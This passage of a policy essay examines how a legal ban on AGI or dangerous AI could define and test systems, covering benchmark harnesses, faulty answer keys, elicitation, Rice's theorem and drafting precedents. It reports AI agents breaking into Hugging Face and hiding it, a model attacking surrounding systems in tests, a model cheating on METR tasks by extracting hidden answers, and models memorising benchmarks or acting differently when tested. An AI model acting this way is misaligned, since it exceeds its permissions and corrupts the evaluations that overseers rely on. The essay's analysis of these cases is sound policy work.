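Capability tests also don't measure how a model tends to behave. After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July, OpenAI built simulated tasks that tempted models to attack surrounding systems instead of doing the assigned work. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did. Astra clearly has the more dangerous capabilities, but Sol behaved more dangerously in this test. A law based only on capability would put stricter controls on Astra, which makes sense if the main fear is that criminals will use it. If the fear is that a model will act without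 permission, the law needs to use both measurements, and a good result on one behaviour test is weak evidence of how a model will behave in other situations.

A further problem is that general models acquire listed skills that no one set out to teach them. According to thezvi, Anthropic avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks, but the model still ended up closer to the much stronger Mythos 5 than to its predecessor, Opus 4.8, in cyber skill. Skill at ordinary programming probably accounts for much of this, since finding a flaw in a program takes many of the same abilities as fixing one.

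The restraint had some effect. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of its cyber tests. But Opus 5.5, released two months after Opus 5, matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in its system card. A developer who only wants a better programming assistant may therefore produce a model that the law bans, and learn this after paying for the training.

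This weakens the main attraction of a capability test, which is that it spares harmless general systems. The most useful general models are becoming dangerous by the companies' own standards. Astra is rated High for biological and chemical weapons, and Opus 5.5 has CB-1 capabilities. A ban at roughly that level would remove both, along with the chatbots and call-centre agents built on them. A ban at OpenAI's Critical level would remove only Astra, if the regulator agreed with OpenAI's reading of the evidence. Goertzel and Pitt's economic argument therefore applies to a capability ban as well, even though generality is not one of its criteria.

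Breadth also still determines how much testing a regulator has to do. A chess engine doesn't need to be tested for knowledge of virology, however much its chess improves, but a frontier model needs every test on the list, repeated after each major upgrade. An official therefore has to judge which systems are broad, but the judgement can be much rougher than a ban on generality requires. If the official wrongly classifies a household robot as general, the robot has to go through some unnecessary virology tests, but its maker can still sell it afterwards.

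## Running the test and trusting the result

Whether a law measures generality or danger, an official eventually has to test a particular model. In the simplest case, the law names a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) and bans every system that scores 80 percent or more. In September 2026, an official applying such a rule could have both banned and cleared GPT-6 Astra on the same day.

### Setting up the test

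ARC-AGI-3, the newest of the puzzle tests that grew out of Chollet's work, consists of turn-based games without instructions. A system has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and it scores well if it needs few moves compared with people. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, reports running Astra with two harnesses. The best score was 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter harness.

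The harnesses differ mainly in what the model can remember. With the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests, and condenses a conversation that gets too long. Testers can also set how much reasoning the model does before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
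| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the line at 80 percent, Astra is legal in every row of the first column and illegal in every row of the second. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. Moving the line to 50 percent would make things worse, because the verdict in the Standard harness would then also depend on the effort setting. Cost is no reason to prefer the weaker setup, since its 62.7 percent run cost about $26,000 and the 99.9 percent run cost about $19,000.

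OpenAI had already noticed the problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI wanted a higher score, but it says ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex use the same two settings, so the higher figure is closer to what customers get.

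Under a ban, the two sides would swap arguments. The developer would defend the Standard harness and have a reasonable case, since it gives every company's model the same interface and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games through that interface. The regulator would want the adapter, and would be right if the law is about what a model can do, because testing with the Standard harness would clear a model that people already use in a more capable form.

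Mixing the two is an easy mistake. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, even though Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 percent. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a controlled comparison of three harnesses on five models, describes a related error, in which two teams each test a different model with their own best harness and then compare the models.

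A statute could specify both the harness and the score, so that two officials would reach the same result. But a developer could build a model that relies on features the official harness lacks. The law could instead require testing with the developer's best harness, but officials would then have to trust the developer to hand it over.

A harness can also solve too much of the task for the model. ARC Prize tested Astra in a third setup where it could run its own code, and for one maze game Astra wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and moving patrols. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Astra wrote these tools itself, but if a tester had supplied the maze solver, a much weaker model might have done as well.

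### Deciding what counts as a success

METR (2026) ran into a different problem in June, when it tested Sol on software tasks to measure its 50 percent time horizon. This is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same type of harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

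METR could treat those attempts in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

A small example shows why the estimates fall in this order. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks, solves five honestly, cheats on two and fails three. Its success rate is 5 out of 10 if cheating counts as failure, 5 out of 8 if the tester discards the cheated tasks, and 7 out of 10 if cheating counts as success. The differences were much larger for Sol because the choice affected the long tasks, where METR has little data.

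METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. If a law set the limit at 50 hours, Sol would be legal by the first method and illegal by the other two. The confidence interval for the second method runs from far below that limit to far above it.

The right way to score an attempt in which the model steals the answer depends on what the legislature fears. If the law is about automating long software projects, it makes sense to count the attempt as a failure, because the model hasn't shown that it can do the job. But getting at hidden files takes skill, and a legislature worried about hacking wouldn't want that recorded as a failure. Discarding the attempts has a drawback too, since it left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

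METR believes that the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so two agencies that score cheating by the same rule could still get different results if their instructions differ.

METR still concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This is a sensible judgement, but it is no longer the result of the test. METR also disclosed that OpenAI had to approve the report and could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR says it changed none of its conclusions, and advises readers not to interpret the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

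### Faults in the questions

Some benchmarks contain many faulty questions. FrontierMath consists of very hard mathematics problems written and vetted by expert mathematicians. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. A month later, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42 percent, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

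When an answer key is wrong, a model loses marks for correct answers. With enough of these errors, even a model that answers every question correctly could score below the legal threshold for a ban, and the ban would then never apply.

SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, came close to having this problem. Its 500 tasks come from public software projects. The model reads a description of a bug and changes the code, and automatic tests check the change. Three experts had reviewed each task before OpenAI published the benchmark in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model could not solve consistently in 64 runs. Of these, 59.4 percent had serious faults. In one, the tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name failed.

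That percentage is about 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the whole benchmark. A model that solved every task except those 82 would score about 84 percent. The best score at the time was 80.9 percent.

Some models passed faulty tasks anyway, because they remembered the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One task's tests required a new setting that the description did not explicitly ask for, and GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it recalled the setting from the software's release notes. Every leading model OpenAI checked could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. A high score on this benchmark therefore partly measures what was in the training data.

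In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but by July it had withdrawn the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The leading models' score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months.

Those figures imply that the models passed many broken tasks. If 30 percent of the 731 tasks are broken, about 512 are sound. A score of 80.3 percent means 587 passes, so at least 75 must have been on broken tasks. Some broken tasks have tests that check too little and accept an incomplete fix, which may explain some of these passes. The models may also have copied solutions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models took solutions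 from the projects' records of past changes.

The faults therefore push scores in both directions, so an official can't correct for them by raising or lowering the line. Careful reviewers also disagree about which questions are faulty. OpenAI's AI-assisted review found 200 broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro, while the software engineers it hired found 249. A company that missed the legal limit by three questions could probably find experts who objected to enough questions to change the result.

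### How long a test stays useful

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Even a carefully built benchmark can become saturated quickly.

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and announced in February 2026 that it had stopped reporting scores on it. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in the previous six months, and because some tasks were faulty, a model that didn't remember the answers couldn't score much higher.

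ARC-AGI-3 lasted about six months after its release, which the software developer Simon Willison dates to March 2026. On the Standard harness, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4 percent, Sol scored 7.8 percent, and Astra later scored 62.7 percent. Only the Provider Adapter score of 99.9 percent amounts to saturation, so whether the benchmark is finished also depends on the harness.

Saturation is mainly a problem for ranking models. A ban could in principle keep using a saturated test, because a model that scores 99 percent exceeds an 80 percent threshold however other models score. The more serious problem is that legislators choose a hard test believing that only a dangerous system could pass it, and people still disagree about what a system is after it passes. ARC Prize said at the launch that a saturated score would not prove AGI. It calls Astra's result meaningful progress but doesn't claim that Astra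 is AGI, partly because the games have fixed rules and definite goals that the real world lacks. A legislature that adopted the test in March would have had to decide by September whether to ban Astra on evidence that ARC Prize considered insufficient to prove AGI.

Replacing the test with a much harder one should make it last longer, but the new test may be too hard to identify proto-AGI. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* contains 68 problems that were unsolved as of August 2026. A system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a program that checks proofs, so the test needs no answer key, although somebody could still translate a conjecture into Lean incorrectly. With a budget of $300 per problem, Astra solved about two problems (3 percent). The test is useless for finding proto-AGI because a chess engine, a call-centre agent and nearly every human mathematician would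 all score zero.

Keeping the questions secret helps a test stay useful. Epoch has published only twelve of the FrontierMath problems, but OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to a subset of it. A company with the questions could train its model to answer them or, if a high score would get the model banned, to get them wrong.

### Why failing a test proves little

If a model completes a sound task without cheating or remembering the answer, the official knows that it can do the task. A failure is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that the model failed with one harness, one set of instructions and a limited number of attempts. Somebody else may find a better combination:

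$$\text{best score in the setups tried} \;\le\; \text{best score in all possible setups}$$

Elicitation is testers' effort to bring the left side of this inequality as close as possible to the right, though they can never be sure how close they have come.

The number of attempts alone can decide the result. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 1 percent of attempts, a tester who tries 20 times has about an 82 percent chance of seeing no successes (0.99^20 ≈ 0.82). The tester would need about 300 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. An attacker who can automatically retry a thousand times would succeed about ten times.

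Most benchmarks also measure average performance, but this test needs to measure the best a system can do when it has enough resources. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) distinguishes the two. Measuring an average needs a large sample, but for the best performance the paper favours a few long, realistic tasks in which people step in when something irrelevant, such as a CAPTCHA, gets in the way. These tasks are expensive. They are also hard to standardise, which conflicts with the demand that two officials get the same answer.

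Published results often leave out what an official would need to judge how hard the testers tried to elicit a model's abilities. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that without an account of the elicitation, a claim about a model's ability is only a claim about one testing configuration. It cites METR's 2024 finding that, on certain tasks, differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between versions of a model. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which studies elicitation directly, gave models larger token budgets, condensed histories and repeated chances to submit an answer, but still calls its results a conservative lower bound.

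Models can also recognise when they are being tested and behave differently from how they behave in ordinary use.

A failure can go out of date too, because developers keep finding ways to get more from a finished model. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed the techniques available at the time, such as teaching a model to use a web browser or having it generate many answers and pick the best. To compare them, they worked out how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement:

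$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

Here *C* is the compute used to train the model, and *C′* is the compute needed to match its improved score without the technique. Most of the techniques had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20, with very little extra training. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that had learned to use a calculator and a search engine, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on some tests of facts and arithmetic.

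For a ban based on compute, a gain of 5 would mean that a model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations could perform like one trained with 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the threshold in S. 5493. Davidson and colleagues warn against reading too much into any single figure, because they took the results from other people's papers and many of the techniques help in only one area. A calculator, for example, improves arithmetic, while more training compute tends to improve nearly everything.

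More recent work suggests that further improvements are possible. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) used stronger models to write harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, without changing its parameters. Without a harness, the small model averaged 49 percent across four benchmarks. With the best automatically written harness, it scored 100 percent on one of them, and on all four it beat a much larger model that had no harness. The largest gains came where the stronger model could turn the reasoning into fixed steps, so some of the ability was arguably in the harness. That may not matter much to a regulator once anyone can download the harness and use it with the small model.

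Davidson and colleagues recommend a safety buffer, with protective measures beginning below the level of ability people consider dangerous. A legal line would need this buffer in addition to the allowance for faster progress and test error. For example, if later tools could raise a model's score by 15 points, a line meant to catch systems at 80 would have to be at 65, and would ban a larger number of harmless systems. Nobody can know the right size of the buffer in advance, because it depends on techniques that don't exist yet.

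### What Rice's theorem rules out

An official can't, in general, avoid testing by analysing the program itself. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, concerns what a program does rather than how its author wrote it. If some programs have a property of this kind and others don't, no single procedure can examine every possible program and always report correctly whether it has the property.

The proof uses an older result by Alan Turing, that no procedure can tell for every program whether it will eventually halt or run forever. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) sets out the standard version. Applied to intelligence, it goes like this:

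1. Suppose someone has a perfect checker that can say of any program whether it is superintelligent.
2. Take any program T, and write a new program that first runs T and then, if T halts, behaves exactly like a known superintelligent system.
3. The new program is superintelligent if T halts. If T never halts, the new program never does anything.
4. By asking the checker about the new program, one could find out whether T halts. Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every T, so the perfect checker can't exist.

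*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) uses the same construction to show that no general procedure can decide whether a program will harm people. It concludes from Rice's theorem that none can decide whether a machine is superintelligent either, so people may not know when such machines have arrived. This looks like a mathematical proof that Goertzel and Pitt were right.

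Rice's theorem doesn't make the test impossible, because the theorem is about all possible programs and a regulator has a particular one. Fox (2024) stresses in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that the theorem doesn't prevent anyone from settling the question for a given program. Similarly, Turing's result doesn't stop a programmer from proving that a simple program halts.

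Fox also thinks Alfonseca and colleagues applied the theorem to the wrong kind of property. Rice's theorem covers only properties that depend entirely on a program's answers, and intelligence plausibly depends on speed as well. If ChatGPT had given the same answers but taken a year over each one, people would probably have thought it less intelligent. If speed does matter, two programs with identical answers could differ in intelligence, and the theorem doesn't apply. Fox concludes only that nobody has proved a general test impossible.

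A practical legal test avoids the difficulty by setting a time limit. Suppose the law covers any system that completes at least 80 of 100 listed tasks, with an hour for each. An official can check any program in at most 100 hours by running it on each task and stopping it when the hour is up. The trick in the proof no longer works, because a program that waits for T to finish can run out of time.

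Such a test doesn't measure how the system would do on tasks that aren't on the list, and checking every possible input is impossible. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^500 possible prompts that are just 100 tokens long. But this is the ordinary problem of judging from a sample, which regulators also face when they test medicines and aircraft.

Proof can still help with programs built in a restricted way. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no procedure can check an arbitrary model for alignment, by which they mean that its outputs satisfy a chosen standard. But they point out that developers can assemble systems from parts they have already proved to meet that standard. Alfonseca and colleagues mention train scheduling as a field where engineers already verify programs this way, though they don't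 think the method could extend to a superintelligence that deals with the whole world.

For some narrow systems, a fairly simple argument of this kind is enough. A chess engine takes a position and returns a move, and an official who has read the code that produces its output knows that no harness or prompt will make it write Python. The same reasoning applies to the protein-structure model, taken on its own, because it returns the positions of atoms. A call-centre agent returns text, which could be about anything, so an official has no comparable way to rule out what it might write.

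## Wording the test as law and deciding who applies it

An official can be sure that a chess engine will never write Python, but most decisions about systems that produce text will rest on incomplete evidence. The wording of the ban determines who makes those decisions and whether a developer could have known the answer beforehand.

### A number or a description

Lawyers call a ban on training runs above 10^25 operations a rule, and a ban on AI that exceeds people "across most domains" a standard. A rule gives a certain answer but is easy to evade, for instance by stopping training at 9.9 × 10^24 operations. A standard can cover evasions that nobody foresaw, but a developer may not find out what it means until a court decides.

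In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the Harvard legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguished rules from standards by when the law's content is decided. With a rule, such as a ban on driving faster than 55 miles per hour, lawmakers decide what is allowed before anyone acts, whereas with a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, a court decides afterwards. Rules therefore cost more to write, but standards cost more to apply, because each case needs its own inquiry and everyone affected has to pay for advice in the meantime.

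In a simplified version of his argument, a rule costs *F* to write, and deciding one case costs *r* under the rule and *s* under the standard. The rule is cheaper overall when the number of cases, *n*, is large enough:

$$n > \frac{F}{s - r}$$

Suppose the research behind a rule costs $20 million, checking one system against the rule costs $10,000, and a full expert review of one system costs $2 million. The rule is cheaper than expert review once there are more than about ten systems to judge. On this reasoning, the law should use a rule for call-centre agents, since there are thousands of them, and could afford to judge a few frontier models one at a time. However, a compute threshold needs rewriting every year or two as training becomes more efficient, so a legislature would have to pay much of the $20 million again each time.

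Kaplow also warned against comparing a crude rule with a subtle standard and then concluding that the rule makes mistakes because it is a rule. A rule can have as many exceptions as its drafters are willing to write. The EU guidelines combine a rule, the figure of 10^23 operations, with a standard, the exception for models that "exceptionally" lack generality.

### What a criminal ban has to tell a defendant

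The choice matters more when people can go to prison. The Sanders–Casar bill, S. 5493, provides for prison sentences of up to 20 years and what its sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". They compare the sentences to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, according to the release reprinted in Orlando Advocate. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the 20-year sentence could apply to certain company decision-makers and outside individuals who recklessly violate the law.

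The US vagueness doctrine voids laws whose meaning people have to guess at, and criminal laws so loose that police and prosecutors can enforce them however they like. The Supreme Court tolerates more vagueness in business regulation, because companies can take legal advice or ask the agency what a rule means, and less where the penalty is criminal. A rule that could send an AI executive to prison is both a business regulation and a criminal law.

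A law isn't invalid just because it involves a matter of degree. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the Supreme Court upheld criminal penalties for unreasonable restraints of trade, and Justice Holmes observed that people's fates often depend on estimating matters of degree correctly. A developer therefore can't expect a statute to give an exact score.

A closer precedent is *Johnson v. United States* (2015). A federal law lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes that posed "a serious potential risk of physical injury". The Court struck this clause down because judges had to estimate the risk from an imagined typical version of the crime, and the law also didn't tell them how much risk was enough. It did so even though some crimes clearly fell within the clause.

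S. 5493 has a similar weakness in its ban on "precursor" traits, those that "could lead to" superintelligence. To apply that phrase alone, a jury would have to imagine how a technology might develop and decide how likely superintelligence has to be. A court could ignore the phrase and apply the bill's much clearer list of six traits if that list is complete. If the six are only examples, the general phrase would still apply and raise the same problem as in *Johnson*.

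Reason objects that the penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so prosecutors would still have to prove that the defendant knew of the risk. That would be fairly easy for some traits. Axios reports that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face acknowledged to one another that they were violating their instructions, and tried to hide it. An executive who had read about that and deployed a similar model without further checks would struggle to claim ignorance of the risk.

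Requiring proof of recklessness helps much less with the phrase "exceeds human cognitive performance". An executive might know every score the model has received and still not know whether it has to outperform a median adult or a specialist to meet the legal definition. Being more careful with the model can't resolve that doubt, because it is about what the words mean.

### Three earlier bans on blurred categories

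Legislatures have banned things that are hard to define before. Three cases are especially useful because each uses a different drafting method and has a record of at least ten years.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, had to ban poison gas without banning the chemical industry. Chlorine can kill people, but it also disinfects drinking water. The treaty counts all toxic chemicals and their precursors as weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", as long as the types and quantities fit those purposes. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The treaty also has three lists of chemicals to guide inspections, but the ban covers unlisted chemicals too.

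The criterion proved useful in 2018, when attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England. Using it as a weapon was already illegal, even though member states did not add that family of chemicals to the lists until the following year. Member states have destroyed all the stockpiles they declared, more than 70,000 tonnes. But the definition has not prevented every attack it covers. Syria joined in 2013, and the treaty organisation's investigators later blamed its government for further attacks, some of them with chlorine.

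An American court had to deal with the same breadth. Carol Anne Bond put irritant chemicals on the door handle and letterbox of a woman who had an affair with her husband. The woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb, and federal prosecutors charged Bond under the law that implements the treaty. In 2014 the Supreme Court read the law narrowly and threw out the conviction, although Justice Scalia thought the text plainly covered what Bond had done.

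An AI version might ban general-purpose models except where a developer intends them for a permitted purpose and their breadth fits that purpose. The second condition is more promising because a developer would have to justify building a billing assistant on a model that can answer virology questions. NatWest's team could justify using a general model because the newer ones classified its fraud cases more accurately. An official would then have to decide how large a gain in accuracy justifies a given amount of breadth.

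A legal test based on purpose suits chemicals better than AGI. A chemical attack requires somebody who wants to poison people, so intent is a good guide to danger. But part of the fear about AGI is that a system will do harm its developer never wanted. Almost every AGI developer also has a peaceful purpose, and a general-purpose model has no particular purpose.

US drug law includes a test based on resemblance. In the 1980s, chemists were selling slightly altered versions of banned drugs, and each version was legal until the government listed it. The Federal Analogue Act of 1986 covers substances intended for human consumption whose chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug on either of the two strictest lists. Most courts also require prosecutors to show that the substance has a substantially similar effect, or that the seller claimed or intended that it would.

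In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), expert chemists disagreed about whether a compound was similar enough to two banned drugs, and a federal court in Colorado held the law too vague to apply to that compound. Other courts have mostly upheld the Act. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court required proof that defendants knew they were dealing with a controlled substance, or knew the features that made the substance an analogue, and said this requirement eased concerns about vagueness. Congress still kept returning to lists, banning 26 synthetic drugs by name or type in 2012 and permanently banning a class of fentanyl relatives, defined by specific changes to the molecule, in 2025.

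A drafter could borrow the method from drug law by naming a reference model, such as GPT-6 Astra without its safeguards, and banning anything substantially similar or better. This would avoid having to define AGI. But similarity of structure, which chemists can draw on paper, would be nearly useless for AI because a chatbot and a weather model can share the same basic design. The comparison would have to be about abilities, and the result could then depend on the choice of harness, as Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 did. If the aim is to stop AGI before anybody builds it, there is also nothing to list yet, whereas Congress listed drugs that people were already taking.

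The 1994 federal ban on assault weapons used a checklist. It banned certain guns by name, along with any semi-automatic rifle that took a detachable magazine and had at least two of five features: a folding or telescoping stock, a pistol grip, a bayonet mount, a flash suppressor (or a barrel threaded for one), and a grenade launcher. It also banned new magazines holding more than ten rounds and exempted about 650 hunting and sporting guns by name.

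The checklist was simple enough for anyone to apply, but that also made it easy to evade. Manufacturers removed the bayonet mount and the flash suppressor and went on selling otherwise similar rifles. Koper, Woods and Roth (2004), in *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban*, noted that the listed features had little to do with how the guns worked. They found that crimes with the banned guns had fallen in the cities they studied, but that these guns had never accounted for more than about 8 percent of gun crime. They expected a renewed ban to have little effect on gun violence, perhaps too little to measure. They also noted that the enormous stock of older magazines that remained legal had undercut the magazine limit, which does affect how many shots someone can fire. Congress let the ban expire that year.

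A checklist for AI might count long-term memory, web access, the ability to run code and the ability to start copies of itself. All of these can be part of the harness, the software around a model, so a developer could sell a model without them and let customers add them back within hours. Restoring a rifle's bayonet mount, by contrast, takes metalwork. An exemption for existing models, like the one for older magazines, would let anyone who holds a copy keep improving its harness.

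### Whether a ban needs a bright line

People who want an AGI ban disagree about whether it needs a precise definition of AGI, and the legal record can support either side. TsviBT, a pseudonymous writer, asked in 2024 whether a fuzzy definition really rules out a ban, given how often the law relies on fuzzy concepts. Whether a killing is murder depends on what the killer intended and believed, which nobody can observe directly. A ban could similarly depend on whether someone is trying to build AGI. TsviBT was also willing to accept a ban that people could physically evade, arguing that outlawing the research would still slow it down because researchers generally want to publish and to do work that their society approves of.

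An offence based on intent would have covered OpenCog, Goertzel and Pitt's example, because its developers openly said they were aiming at AGI. But under such a law developers would stop saying so, and a company that sincerely wants only a better programming assistant can end up with much the same model as a company pursuing AGI.

Hernandez (2025), a lawyer, argues in *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome* that society can absorb a court's mistake about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, but not one that lets through a system capable of causing extinction. Companies would also treat a vague definition as they treat tax law. Multinationals pay lawyers to get them as close to tax evasion as they legally can, and Hernandez guesses that they avoid perhaps 80 percent of what the law was meant to collect. A ban that companies could avoid to that extent would be worthless.

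Hernandez also objects to definitions that refer to the outcome, such as "AI that could lead to human extinction". A law has to take effect before the harm, and nobody can prove that a system would cause extinction until it is too late. Hernandez wants lawmakers to ban measurable precursors instead, such as demonstrated abilities to replicate, deceive or seize resources. The second half of the Sanders–Casar definition, on systems capable of disempowering humanity, is the kind of wording Hernandez warns against, while the list of precursor traits is closer to what Hernandez recommends.

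Hernandez's model is nuclear arms control, which uses figures of 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Inspectors use the first two figures to plan their checks, and the third comes from export guidelines that a group of supplier countries agreed among themselves. None of them sets the point where a ban begins, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't define "nuclear weapon". Governments could leave the term undefined because they all knew what a bomb was, but there is no such agreement about AGI.

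Numerical limits for AI also go out of date faster than those for plutonium. One reader of the post suggested three red lines, including a ban on training any model expected to score above 86 percent on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. OpenAI had reported a score of 86.4 percent for GPT-4 in 2023.

Another reader, who works in Tokyo, defended ambiguity. In that reader's experience, Japan's tax authority deliberately leaves the line unclear and decides when a company has violated the spirit of the law. It publishes answers to companies' questions but won't be bound by them if somebody exploits a loophole in bad faith, so companies stay further from the line. The reader concedes that this method could invite corruption and relies on the agency's professionalism. An American prosecutor could not use it to send anyone to prison, though an agency that issues licences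 might be able to use a similar one.

Hernandez is right that a definition based on extinction would be useless in court. But the tax example counts against bright lines at least as much as against fuzzy ones, because companies can plan most precisely around a limit they know exactly. Tax law usually combines the two, with exact rates and limits plus a general clause against transactions whose only real purpose is avoiding tax. The first summary by Sanders and Casar includes a similar provision, which would punish attempts to "circumvent" the bill's prohibitions. A compute cap with such a clause could catch a developer that splits one training run into two for no technical reason, but it would not catch one that had found a way to train with less compute.

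### Permitted uses, licences and filters

A legislature that can't write an exact test can rely on it less, for example by listing the systems it allows. Officials could permit chess engines, weather models and protein-structure models by describing their outputs, but that doesn't work for the call-centre agent, whose output is text. The inventor of a new kind of narrow system would also have to wait for an official to add it to the list, while established companies lobbied over the entries.

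Licensing makes a system above some line illegal until its developer gets permission. Under S. 5493, companies would need a charter to build an advanced model and approval to deploy it. Tom's Guide reports that the new department could also order a system disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled.

This takes much of the vagueness out of the criminal law. The crime becomes training an advanced model without a charter, which a developer can easily understand. The department makes the harder judgement of whether a model is too general or too dangerous, and a developer who gets that wrong is usually refused a charter rather than prosecuted. But since 2024, US courts have no longer deferred to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so a judge could overrule the department's interpretation of "superintelligence" unless Congress had clearly given the department the power to settle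 the question.

A licence also moves the burden of proof, which can matter more than the definition. Suppose an official looks at the evidence and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model has a banned capability. The model is legal if the government has to show that it more likely than not has the capability, but illegal if the developer has to show that the chance is below 5 percent. This change would make every model between 5 and 50 percent illegal, even if the evidence and the wording of the test stayed the same.

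Drug companies already carry this kind of burden. Since 1962, American law has required them to show that a new drug is both safe and effective before they sell it. But a drug trial measures a stated effect in a stated group of patients. An AI developer would have to show that a system lacks an ability, and no number of failed attempts to elicit the ability would prove that. Unless the law specified how much testing was enough, an honest official might never grant a licence, which would turn licensing into a ban on every system above the line.

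Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a milder version on 30 November 2026. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, developers would have to assess risks before training or internally deploying an advanced model, and the government could block models that independent testing found unsafe. He also suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to build its successor. Casar answered that AI too powerful for humans to control must be banned. Amodei's plan still needs a definition of "powerful", but it can be much rougher than the one Casar needs, because a mistake about which models the waiting period covers would cause a delay of a few months at most.

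A low first filter followed by expert review applies Kaplow's point about costs. The filter is a rule because it has to sort thousands of systems cheaply, while the review can be a standard because it deals with only a few. At $2 million a review, reviewing 200 systems costs $400 million and reviewing 2,000 costs $4 billion, so the agency's budget limits how low the filter can be set.

S. 2938 has roughly this structure, with a threshold of 10^26 operations followed by a federal testing programme. According to CongressDocket, the programme includes standardised and classified tests, attacks as sophisticated as those of real jailbreakers and, where feasible, assessments by independent third parties. Secrecy makes the tests harder to game, but it also makes it harder for developers to learn where the line is. A standard normally becomes clearer over time because courts publish their decisions.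 If the reviews are classified, later developers will know hardly more about the line than the first did.

### Regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose that the law select large frontier developers by features of the business, such as spending on AI research and development, instead of classifying their models. The law would then regulate how those companies manage risk across everything they do. Banking and insurance regulators already work partly this way.

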